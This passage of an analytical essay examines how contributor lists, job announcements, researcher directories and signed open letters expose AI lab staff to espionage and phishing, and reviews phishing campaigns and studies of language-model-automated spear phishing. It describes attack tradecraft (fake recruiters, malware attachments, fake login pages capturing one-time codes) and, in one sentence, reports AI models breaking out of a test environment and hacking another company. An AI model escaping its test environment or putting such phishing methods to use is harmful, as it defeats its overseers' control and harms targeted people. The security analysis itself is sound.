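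- they agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy or integrity.

The committee wants journals to acknowledge everyone else as contributors. It also expects each author to be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which parts.

AI developers don't have to follow these rules, and 3,295 people probably couldn't, since most of them can't have revised the text. Google's heading, "Contributors", is correct by the ICMJE's standard, but the report's entry on arXiv, the free archive where most AI papers first appear, lists the same people as authors. The ICMJE's rules also show why a company shouldn't add names merely to make a list longer and safer. Each person added without a real share in the work would make the list less useful to an adversary, but also less truthful.

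Responsibility for a paper is easiest to judge when something goes wrong. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* describes how the university, after a confidential review, told arXiv that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the findings in a paper posted there. MIT understood that only an author could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper. Because the paper was signed, MIT had someone it could direct to make that request, but the author did not make it, and MIT's instruction did not get the paper withdrawn.

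ArXiv has since made authors answer more directly for mistakes. In 2026 it announced that it would ban authors for up to a year if their papers contained references invented by a language model, according to Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's computer science section, argued that nobody can trust the rest of a paper if its authors clearly haven't checked a model's output. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, objected that an author may be unable to check a co-author's reference because it is in a foreign language or on an unfamiliar subject.

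His objection is especially strong for a list as long as Google's. Penalizing all 3,295 people for one false reference would be absurd, but if none of them is blamed, the list no longer shows who is responsible. The June version of the Gemini report deals with this practically by giving readers a shared mailbox for questions.

A company can also take responsibility without naming anyone. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the section on alignment, or whether the model behaves as its makers intend. According to the change log, OpenAI clarified how its tests worked and added that an absence of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in every setting. No named author had to request the change, but the company also decides what to correct. A scientist who has signed a report has her own reputation to protect, so she has a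 reason to object if her employer leaves a mistake in place.

Readers need authors' names less often to judge conflicts of interest. When Google tests its own model, the company's name already reveals the most important conflict. Names matter more when an outside group does the testing, because readers may want to know whether any of its members used to work for the developer or own shares in it.

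### Whether a paper can be anonymous

ArXiv requires papers to name their authors and forbids submitters to misrepresent their identity. Researchers who have removed their names for conference review have to restore them before posting the paper on arXiv. But arXiv accepts an organisation as an author. OpenAI first posted the GPT-4 report with "OpenAI" as its only author, although the document named hundreds of people. A developer can therefore publish openly under the company's name, without naming its staff or using false names.

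NeurIPS, the conference whose papers MacroPolo used to trace researchers' careers, hides authors' names from reviewers while they judge a paper. The organisers know the names and use them to avoid assigning reviewers their own colleagues' work. The conference publishes the names once it accepts a paper, so the anonymity protects the fairness of the review but doesn't keep the names from outsiders afterwards.

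Science has a tradition of pseudonyms. William Sealy Gosset published his best-known statistical method, still called Student's t-test, as "Student" in 1908 because his employer, the brewer Guinness, did not let staff publish under their own names. More recently, the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* has let authors use pseudonyms if they fear for their careers or their safety. Researchers can build a reputation under a pseudonym they keep for years, so Gosset got some credit for his work, but he would have had trouble using it to find another job without revealing who he was.

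### Naming people without their roles

Google's block of names is a compromise between full credit and no names. An engineer can use it to prove that she worked on Gemini 2.5, but it doesn't confirm to a stranger that she works on training. Broad headings, such as DeepSeek's "Research & Engineering", also obscure what each person does, though to a lesser degree.

Leaving roles out of a report hurts some contributors more than others. Brin and Hassabis lose nothing, because everyone knows what they do. A researcher with a dozen papers on training methods loses little, since a future employer can read those. An engineer who has spent two years keeping the training runs going and has published nothing else loses the most, because in a list of 3,295 names her contribution looks the same as that of someone who gave the project a few weeks. In its acknowledgements, *Gemini 2.5* describes the individual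 contribution of only one person, an independent developer outside Google who set the model to play a Pokémon game.

Unfortunately, the unpublished engineer is also the person the compromise protects best. An adversary can work out the speciality of the researcher with a dozen papers from what he has published, so leaving out his role does little for him. The same is true of Tamsin Orrell, the invented specialist in machine failures, because her thesis and conference talk already reveal her speciality. For the unpublished engineer, the heading might be the only public evidence of what she does, so removing it gives her real protection but may leave her with no public proof of her work.

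A company could reduce this harm by privately confirming a researcher's role to an employer she chooses, although she would then depend on the goodwill of a company she may want to leave. It could also publish roles later, once they are less useful to an adversary, but the delay would have to be long. After 19 months, more than half of Google's leads from 2023 were still on the list, and DeepSeek kept most of its key team for at least a year.

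### Holding back the paper instead

Google has also delayed some of its papers on generative AI, which is different from hiding names but easy to confuse with it. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding papers it considered strategic for six months and putting all papers through stricter internal review, according to Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The newspaper's sources said the reason was competition. Google researchers had described the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in an open paper in 2017, and OpenAI had built its GPT models on it. A current researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company releasing that paper now.

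Delaying a paper by six months protects its method, because six months is a useful lead over a competitor in AI. The delay also hides the authors' names as a side effect, but this matters much less to someone compiling a target list, because people usually stay in their jobs for longer than that. When the paper appears, its authors are as exposed as they would have been without the delay. Removing the names hides the authors but still lets rivals read the method on the day the paper comes out.

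Withholding a paper conceals both its authors' names and its findings, but has the greatest drawbacks. Its authors get no credit, and scientists outside the company can't check the result for errors or build on it. A former DeepMind researcher complained to a newspaper that the company now cared more about products than about publishing results for the general good. Hiding only the names doesn't reduce what the public learns about the technology.

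Developers decide separately how much to disclose about a model and how much to disclose about who did the work. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety, but named the people who looked after the training run. Google's *Gemini 2.5* described how the company kept training going when chips failed, losing seconds instead of ten minutes or more, but left rivals to work out which of 3,295 people had made that possible.

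## Job announcements, recruiters' lists and signed open letters

Google decided how its 3,295 contributors would appear in the Gemini report, but researchers also publish their own names when they expect to benefit. They announce new jobs so that colleagues and future employers can find them, and they sign open letters to make a cause more credible. Adversaries can read these announcements and letters too.

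### Meta's search for researchers

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, began recruiting leading AI researchers from competitors and contacted some of them himself. Fortune (2025) cited press reports of "The List", a compilation of people he hoped to hire for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman claimed that Zuckerberg had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that some researchers were so surprised to hear from Zuckerberg that they doubted the messages were his.

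In July 2025 the technology talk show TBPN published the Metis List, a ranking of 100 AI researchers that gives an idea of how someone can compile such a list. TBPN Digest's *TBPN launches the Metis List ranking the world's top 100 AI researchers* (2025) describes the method. The compilers started with the top 5,000 researchers on Google Scholar, a search engine that counts citations of research papers. They narrowed these down by citations, number of papers and research interests, and by asking contacts at the major AI developers. They also built on an unnamed list that had been going around Silicon Valley and that Zuckerberg had reportedly used.

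A few months earlier, Zegart and Johnston had ranked DeepSeek's staff using only public records. Contacts inside the companies can fill some of the gaps in those records, because they know who joined recently and who does important work without publishing it. But the Metis List ranks people largely by reputation, which is a poor guide to access. It also isn't entirely serious, since it puts Alan Turing, who died in 1954, in sixth place. Some of the living researchers on it chose to stay anonymous.

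Meta's recruits had less choice about their exposure. On 30 June 2025 CNBC published an internal memo in which Zuckerberg named 11 of them. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one each from Anthropic and the hardware company Sesame, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. (Fortune mentions only five from OpenAI.) On 19 July an X user posted what he said was a list of all 44 people in Meta's superintelligence team. He said he got it from an anonymous Meta employee, according to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*. NDTV's *List of 44 people in Meta's Superintelligence team revealed* gives the same figures, but they come from the same post.

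If the list is genuine, it is more useful to an adversary than the memo, because it also covers seniority and country of origin. About a fifth of the 44 people on it were at level 8 or above, and half had come from China. An intelligence service can use country of origin to work out whose relatives live within its reach. The man who posted the list also guessed that each person earned between $10 million and $100 million a year, which might interest criminals. One colleague's spreadsheet was enough to reveal this information, whether or not any of the 44 had announced a new job.

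### What an adversary learns from a job change

In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team. Two days after his announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that such researchers bring more than the knowledge in their papers and code. They can judge which ideas are worth pursuing, have run enormous experiments, and attract other scientists.

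A new employee is easier to deceive than an established one. In her first weeks she gets messages from administrators and managers she has never met, and she can't yet tell an odd request from a normal one. Her access is probably limited at first but likely to grow, and an attacker who gets into her account early can wait until it does.

The date a researcher leaves matters because her knowledge of the old employer's methods loses value as the company changes them. A job announcement reveals a departure on the day it happens, while the asterisks in DeepSeek's reports revealed departures only when the next report came out, sometimes months later.

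A departure also means that somebody has to take over the work, and perhaps the access, at short notice. The remaining colleagues may wonder whether to leave as well, and Axios notes that a major departure can prompt others. A spy posing as a recruiter would probably get more replies from that team than from a settled one.

These are reasons to expect attacks after a job announcement, but they don't show how often attacks happen. Axios reports on what the job moves mean for the companies and doesn't describe an attack on anyone who had announced a move. Claims by firms that sell security training would need independent confirmation, because such firms earn more when customers are worried.

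Famous researchers gain little by keeping quiet about a new job. When Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced that she was leaving, she said she wanted a more focused position. Within days The Information, a technology news site, reported that she was rejoining OpenAI and what she would work on there, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Reporters would not do this for an ordinary engineer, whose own announcement may be the only public record of her move. She could leave out the name of her team and wait three months before posting, when she would know her colleagues and the company's procedures. She can tell her friends privately, so the delay would do her little harm unless she was looking for another job straight away.

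### Directories that collect the announcements

The details of an announcement that disappears from social media within a week may remain in a directory. LLMpeople is a public website that lists AI researchers' biographies, current and former employers, and the model reports they have signed, with a promise of "context, provenance, and respect". It also groups researchers by university, and its *Harvard University* page is presented as a way to trace how people move from a university to the companies that build the most advanced models.

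The Harvard page lists four researchers. Two are listed under companies that, according to their biographies on the same page, they have left. A third researcher's current employer is listed as unclear. The company labels seem to come from reports the researchers signed, while the biographies draw on their homepages, so the two can go out of date at different times. Someone who read only the labels would get two of the four employers wrong, but comparing them with the biographies would show which two people had changed jobs and where they had gone.

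Directories like this are useful to students looking for a supervisor, journalists looking for an expert and companies looking for staff. Everything on the page was already public, but sorting people by university saves an adversary work, because a shared university is an easy way to start a conversation with a stranger. The researcher also doesn't control the page, so it may still list her last employer after she removes it from her own website.

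### Who gains when recruiters can't find people

A company that hides its staff from spies also hides them from other employers. Outside offers raise pay, even for people who turn them down, so a company can save money with a rule it describes as a security measure.

In an invented example, a developer pays each of its 500 researchers $1 million a year. Their names and specialities are public, and each year rivals make offers to 50 of them. The developer keeps all 50 by raising their pay by half, which adds 50 × $500,000 = $25 million a year to its wage bill. If hiding the names halves the number of offers, the developer saves $12.5 million a year and the researchers lose the same amount, even if no spy was using the names.

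According to Axios, some researchers think their skills will command high pay only for a short time, because AI systems may soon do more of the work of building new models. A rule that hides a researcher for two years could keep recruiters from finding them for much of that time. Researchers also change jobs for more computing power, more influence over what a company builds, or an employer whose values they share, and recruiters can't offer these things to people they can't find.

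Employers can reply that turnover is itself a security problem. Every researcher who leaves takes knowledge of unpublished methods with them, and candidates can reveal secrets even in job interviews. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of prospective hires. A recruiter who knows a secret project's codename can ask a candidate precise questions about it.

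Real job offers also make fake ones harder to spot. The Five Eyes governments warned that Chinese spies pose as recruiters, and their messages stand out less to an engineer who hears from several real recruiters every week. If rivals couldn't find her, she would have more reason to suspect a stranger offering a job. Axios adds that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay, which is a legitimate concern but unrelated to spying.

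This reply has some merit, but it makes the employer's two interests harder to separate, since less poaching would serve both. The details of a rule can help show which interest matters more. If the aim is security, the rule should cover everyone with access to secrets, including systems administrators unknown to rivals, and should lapse when someone moves to a job without that access. A rule looks more like an attempt to keep staff if it covers only the most sought-after scientists, or if the company suspends it whenever it wants to publicize a famous new hire. The same test applies to employers that ask staff not to name the company at all.

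A company could also pay researchers for the silence it asks of them. Returning the $12.5 million in the example to the 500 researchers would give each of them $25,000 a year. The company would then have a reason to hide only the people whose exposure worried it.

Hiding researchers' names also hinders rival developers less than it hinders foreign outsiders. Axios describes the leading developers as a closely connected group that hires from the same small pool, so a recruiter can often ask a former colleague who does what. The Metis List was compiled this way. This weakens the suspicion that secrecy is mainly about pay, at least for well-known researchers.

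### Two open letters

Researchers who criticise their industry have a different reason to publish their names. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the "Right to Warn" letter. The Hill reported that six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. They asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns and to support an anonymous way of alerting the public and regulators, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies*.

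Two years later a much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. The letter appeared on 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. On the same day akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list of signatories into a text file, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, and counted them.

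| | "Right to Warn", 2024 | *Pacing the Frontier*, on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 |
| Named | 7 | 867 |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Addressed to | AI companies | The US government |
| Main request | Protection for staff who warn of risks | Tools to slow AI development if necessary |

The number of signatories later passed 1,300. The website lists named signatories with their employer and often their job title, and puts prominent people first, starting with chief scientists and company founders. Anonymous signatories appear with their employer, so a reader can see that someone at Meta signed but not who. The site also publishes comments, with a note that the writers speak in a personal capacity.

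The larger letter was much safer to sign, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were agreeing with their bosses. Both companies endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The position was less clear for the 62 Meta employees among the first 1,134 signatories, because on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg attacked his rivals' talk about AI as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

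Even with this support, almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their employers. Others may have expected no trouble at work but still had good reasons to keep strangers from finding their affiliation online.

### Why a name carries weight

Readers can check whether a named signatory exists, works where she claims to, and has a job that would give her knowledge of the subject. Journalists can ask her questions. She also risks her reputation, and at some companies her career, so readers can infer that she probably means what she signed.

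Names also show that support comes from more than one employer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that he found it striking so many staff from bitter rivals agreed. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported signatories from nearly a dozen firms. If a thousand people had signed anonymously, a sceptic could have suspected that most of them worked for one company with something to gain.

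Famous signatories can also give critics an argument. The Next Web quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who objected that the signatories included people who run these companies and "could just stop". Other critics suspected the large developers of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. An employee without the power to stop anything is less open to these objections than Amodei, but the employee's name attracts less attention.

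Anonymous signatures matter more in a small letter. Without its 267 anonymous signatories, the 2026 letter would still have had 867 names, including several chief scientists. "Right to Warn" would have shrunk from 13 signatories to seven. Because almost half of its signatories were anonymous, readers had to trust that someone had checked who they were.

### Checking a signature without publishing it

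The organiser of an open letter can verify a signature without disclosing the signatory's name. She can email a confirmation link to the signatory's work address, which normally only an employee can use. Once the signatory has confirmed, the organiser publishes the signature as "Anonymous" with the employer's name.

*Pacing the Frontier* lists one OpenAI employee, with his title and employer, only as "roon", the pseudonym by which he is well known online. In a post quoted by thezvi, he said that he had signed with his real name, but that the organisers displayed the pseudonym because they thought it was "cooler". Many people in the field already know the pseudonym, so it still carries his reputation, as "Student" did for Gosset.

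Confirming anonymous signatories through their work email has two weaknesses. The organiser's private file lists people who wanted to stay hidden, so it needs better protection than the public list. The employer also runs the mail system, so it may be able to see who received a confirmation message and identify signatories whose names were withheld from the public.

A ring signature, a cryptographic technique from 2001, could remove the need for the private file. It lets a signatory prove that some member of a group signed a text without revealing which one. Each member of the group needs a public key, and readers need some assurance that the keys belong to real employees. The company could easily confirm this, but it has little reason to do so for its critics. Signatories of most letters will therefore have to trust an organiser.

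### The letter as a staff list

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 listed no authors. In akrolsmir's copy of the letter, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic. At least 266 of them gave their names, since only 267 of all the signatories were anonymous. An outsider could therefore identify more Anthropic employees from the letter than from the system card.

Many signatories gave no title or only "member of technical staff", so they revealed only their affiliation. But at least five OpenAI employees gave a title that mentions pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. People who work on pretraining are more likely than most to have access to training code and perhaps weights. Other signatories gave titles in infrastructure or security. The list also includes a recruiter and an account executive, whose titles suggest that they have no such access.

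Signatories' comments can reveal roles that their job titles conceal. One signatory at Anthropic with the usual vague title mentioned in his comment that he leads pretraining. Leaving out his role would have been safer, but he had a good reason to include it, since readers will take a warning about the speed of AI development much more seriously from the person in charge of training the models.

As a staff directory, though, the letter is far from complete. The researcher Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the number of signatures on the first evening with the number of people LinkedIn showed at each company:

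| Company | Share who had signed | People on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

For an adversary who wants to know who works at Anthropic, LinkedIn is a better starting point than a signed open letter. The letter is mainly useful for identifying people who have no public LinkedIn profile, and for what it adds about those who do.

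The open letter reveals opinions that contributor lists don't, because some of the comments show which engineers are worried about their employer's work. Most known insiders turned only after they had joined, so an intelligence service has reason to look for unhappy employees. A signature alone is weak evidence of unhappiness, because the two companies with the most signatories had endorsed the letter, but a long comment about fear or guilt is stronger evidence.

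Violent opponents of AI could take a researcher's signature on an open letter as a sign that she shares some of their concerns, or as confirmation that she works for a company they hate.

Signatories can't reliably withdraw this information. akrolsmir's copy, which included employers, titles and comments, was online within hours of the launch. Even if a signatory had asked the organisers to remove her name the next morning, anyone could still have found it in that copy.

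The organiser of a long open letter could reduce signatories' exposure without losing much credibility. Readers need the names and titles of perhaps 50 senior people to take the letter seriously. For the other signatories, a verified count for each company would be nearly as convincing, and the organiser could omit job titles by default. A junior engineer could still choose to be named, out of conviction or to stand beside people she admires.

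### A resignation and two named colleagues

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on social media that he was resigning. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two people who still worked at Anthropic then confirmed, under their own names, some of what he had said.

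Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers had already put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent, though without a ten-year limit. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning an AI far more capable than humans. An outsider could only have guessed at that, and readers would have had less reason to trust an anonymous employee, who might have been mistaken or lying.

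Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees were more concerned the more senior they were. Readers have little reason to believe this unless they know that Marks works closely enough with senior colleagues to judge.

The two men revealed little by speaking, since the public could already connect them with their teams. Coxon revealed more. In July he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* with his name and employer but no title. After he resigned, the press reported that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had left with recent knowledge of two leading companies, and his dissatisfaction with both was public. A rival that wanted to build models faster would still have found him an unpromising recruit, because he had resigned in protest at the AI race.

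If Anthropic had forbidden its staff to name their employer, Hubinger and Marks could not have backed Coxon in a way that readers could check. "Right to Warn" had complained that confidentiality agreements kept employees from voicing their concerns in public. A rule against naming one's employer could have the same effect, even if a company introduced it only to protect its staff from spies, unless the rule exempted public warnings about safety.

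## Phishing aimed at named researchers

Contributor lists, directories and open letters make it easy to find out who works at an AI developer, but that doesn't prove attackers use them. Better evidence comes from security companies, which have described several phishing campaigns against small groups of technical specialists, including one against OpenAI in May 2024.

### Fewer than ten recipients

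Proofpoint, an email security company, published the first account that month in its *Security Brief*. Someone had used a free email account to write to fewer than ten people, pretending to have trouble with an AI tool and asking for contact with "technical personnel". Opening the attached file, which supposedly described the problem, would have installed a program that records keystrokes and copies data. All the recipients appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Phishing campaigns are rarely this narrow, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*.

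Five months later OpenAI published *SweetSpecter* (2024), a report titled with the investigators' name for the group. OpenAI disclosed that the attackers had emailed some of its employees at corporate and personal addresses, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. The attachment had the same file name as the one Proofpoint described, so the two companies were almost certainly describing the same campaign.

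OpenAI learned of the emails in May 2024 from a source it considers credible, whose security team had reportedly seen them. OpenAI then contacted the employees and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. In its summary, OpenAI says more broadly that it blocked the emails before they reached employees' inboxes. But employers don't normally filter private mail, and OpenAI did not explain what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts, beyond saying the attempts failed.

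The attackers clearly chose people by affiliation, but there is no public evidence that they chose them by what they could access. Neither company said what jobs the recipients held. Since the attackers asked to be put in contact with technical staff, some recipients may have been a way to reach someone else. Proofpoint wrote that the campaign targeted organisations in academia, private industry and government, so a "direct connection" to the AI organisation may not always have meant a job there.

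Neither company explained how the attackers found the names. Proofpoint used open-source research to connect the recipients with the AI organisation, so the connection was public and the attackers could have found it too. Proofpoint also wrote that almost all recipients' addresses appeared to be publicly available, but this sentence follows a list of the group's earlier targets, such as a telecommunications company and an international media organisation, and may refer only to those targets.

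OpenAI's technical staff were easy to find because the GPT-4 report had listed hundreds of people under narrow role headings 14 months earlier. The use of personal email addresses is more suggestive, because an outsider can often guess a work address from a name and employer but has to find a private one. The attackers may have found the private addresses on homepages, in old papers or in a leaked customer database.

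The attackers' identity and purpose are also uncertain. Earlier research by the security group Cisco Talos had suggested that they spoke Chinese, but Proofpoint had no further evidence for this. Proofpoint thought they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about American plans to limit Chinese access to the technology. The report is very unlikely to have prompted the attack, because Proofpoint recorded the malicious file that same day.

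OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the attackers. The users of these accounts had asked for variations on a job recruitment message and for topics that would interest government employees. None of the requests OpenAI published concerns its own staff.

A company would find it hard to prevent such a small campaign by hiding names. If a developer with 2,000 employees hid 99 per cent of them, outsiders could still find 20, more than twice as many people as SweetSpecter wrote to. Hiding names could still help if those 20 had little access, because an attacker would then have to reach the valuable people from inside the company.

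### Approaches to specialists in other fields

Two campaigns against computer specialists outside the AI companies show more clearly how attackers use a public professional identity. In January 2021 Google disclosed that hackers it attributed to the North Korean government were approaching security researchers at various companies and organisations, who look for software flaws that attackers could exploit. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) describes how the hackers set up a research blog and several Twitter profiles and published analyses of known flaws. Genuine researchers wrote guest posts for the blog without knowing who ran it. When viewers noticed that one of the hackers' demonstration videos was fake, the hackers used a second account to insist that it was real.

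After making contact, the hackers would ask a researcher to work with them on a vulnerability, then send a software project with malware hidden in it. Several other researchers' computers were infected just by following a link to the blog, even though their operating systems and browsers were up to date. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes a later campaign, probably by the same hackers. In one case they spent months discussing shared interests with a researcher. They made first contact on X, moved to a private messaging app, and sent a malicious file only after building a relationship.

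Google did not say how the hackers chose their targets. The hackers needed to know a researcher's subject and have a way to reach her, and they used Twitter, LinkedIn, Telegram, Discord, Keybase and email. Affiliation seems to have mattered little, since the targets worked for many different employers. The hackers could have used the same methods on someone who posted about vulnerabilities under a nickname and never named an employer. To avoid them, a researcher would have had to stop discussing her subject with strangers, which is how many people in the field find collaborators.

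Public information also helps defenders spot the fake profiles. A researcher who receives an offer to collaborate can check whether the sender has a thesis, former colleagues and several years of published work. A recently created blog looks suspicious in a field where honest people have long public records. If most researchers hid their employment and past work, an invented researcher with a thin record would look normal.

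In June 2025, after war broke out between Israel and Iran, hackers began writing to computer science and cybersecurity experts at leading Israeli universities. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group believed to work for the intelligence organisation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The hackers posed as employees of cybersecurity companies and contacted their targets by email or WhatsApp. Their first messages contained no links. Once a target engaged with them, they sent an online meeting invitation that led to a fake Google login page, where they could capture both the password and the temporary code that many accounts also require.

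The group used more than 130 web domains. A Check Point researcher told Jessica Lyons of The Register that the group assigned one or two domains to each target, which suggested dozens of intended targets. Dividing 130 by one or two gives an estimate of 65 to 130 people, which is probably too high because some domains ran the system behind the fake pages.

A professor's affiliation and subject are on her university's website, where students and colleagues need to find them. This information was enough to make a message supposedly from a security company plausible. The hackers had less need to know a target's email address in advance, because they asked for it before sending the link and then filled it in on the fake page to make the page more convincing. They needed a phone number for WhatsApp, but Check Point did not say where they got it.

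Some targets noticed the deception. One saw that the sender had spelled her invented name differently in the message and in the email account, and another refused to use the link because it asked for login details. The experts' knowledge of computer security may have helped them, and an AI researcher who specialises in training data might not have noticed the same things.

### An experiment from 2024

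Finding information about each target used to take a lot of work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could do this work and write the phishing emails too. The experimenters recruited 101 people, mostly through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses. Participants gave their affiliation and field when they signed up. The experimenters told them to expect targeted marketing emails, divided them at random into four groups of about 25, and recorded who clicked on a link.

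| Email | Information behind it | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control group) | Recipients belonged to a university | 12% |
| Written by human experts, the same for the whole group | Recipients were students or researchers | 54% |
| Written by a language model | A profile of each recipient | 54% |
| Written by a language model, with human corrections where needed | A profile of each recipient | 56% |

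A program based on the language model GPT-4o compiled the profiles by searching the web, usually stopping after it had read two to five sources. The profiles included the person's projects, interests and colleagues. Of the profiles, 88 per cent were accurate and useful, 8 per cent described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 per cent described someone else. These figures are consistent with 45, four and two of the 51 people in the two groups that received emails written by the model.

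The program's accuracy is less impressive than it looks because participants had already provided their affiliation and field, which made it easy to find the right person even if the name was common. A company that hid its staff would be trying to withhold these facts, and the experiment doesn't show how accurate the program would have been without them.

The more important result was the time saved. When the experimenters did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes each, including writing the email. The automated version cost about four cents per person. At those rates, profiling and writing to all 3,295 people on Google's Gemini 2.5 list would take about 1,870 hours by hand, nearly a year of full-time work, while the program could do it for about $130. A long list without roles therefore offers less protection than it did when someone had to look up every name.

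Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published the experiment in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, but its click rates date from 2024. Later systems can also look for contact details. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, cites a 2025 system that collected email addresses with 95.9 per cent accuracy and telephone numbers with 71.4 per cent.

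### What a comparison with generic emails measures

Public information about researchers may be less valuable to an attacker than the rise from 12 to 54 per cent suggests, because the adapted spam differed from the other emails in its offer, wording and supposed sender as well as its use of personal information. A well-written generic email might also have done better than the spam.

The human experts' email is a more useful comparison. It offered a whole group places as research assistants, without mentioning anyone's papers or colleagues, and did as well as emails based on individual profiles. Knowing that someone worked or studied at a university was apparently enough. But the groups were so small that the true rate behind a result of 54 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent, so the experiment may have missed a benefit from the detailed profiles. Among recipients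 who explained their reaction, about 40 per cent of those sent the model's emails said that the personal content had made them trust the message, compared with about 20 per cent of those sent the experts' email.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, separated the kinds of information more carefully. They asked 180 working Americans for details about their jobs, had a language model write eight phishing emails for each person, and asked what they would do if they received each one.

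| What the model knew | Would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague's first name and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last of these rates was clearly higher than the rate for the workplace alone. Most of the emails at this level came from a stranger who mentioned the colleague by name. This matters for scientists because anyone can see from a paper with eight authors who worked with whom and on what. Google's block of 3,295 names doesn't show this, since most of the people in it have probably never met. If the result holds for researchers, a short author list makes a phishing email more convincing than a job title does.

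More detail also made people less likely to report an email. Participants chose to report about 25 per cent of the emails that used only their workplace, but about 16 per cent of those that also used a colleague and a project (percentages calculated by combining the survey's figures). If ten employees reported emails at these rates, the added detail would raise the chance that none of them alerted the security team from about 5 to 17 per cent. The participants knew they were looking at phishing and were only saying what they would do, so they would probably report fewer emails of either kind in a real inbox.

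Even the simplest emails mentioned the workplace, so the survey can't show what a company would gain by hiding affiliations. It does show that mistakes can give an attacker away. One participant became suspicious when an email mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of the job. Many others thought a genuine request would have come through a different channel, such as a phone call or the company's chat program.

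Attackers who use automated profiles are likely to make such mistakes. The emails in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* typically used only one or two real facts from a person's social media posts, and the language models invented most of the other names and details. Seventy volunteers rated a sample of these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, at 2.75 against 4.44 on a five-point scale. On average, they also rated the generated emails slightly less suspicious than genuine office emails. But none of the volunteers was the person described, so they couldn't tell which details were false.

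In the largest recent test, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to the real inboxes of about 7,700 people. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), these people were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, and the experimenters started with only their email addresses. They entered the addresses into search engines and found information about people's professional background, activities and interests. According to Phishing Tackle, a security training company, the personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each.

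This study is stronger evidence than the 2024 experiment that public information helps an attacker. It had over 70 times as many participants, and nobody had to supply a field or a job title. But university employees usually have public pages about their work, so searches might turn up less about the staff of a secretive company.

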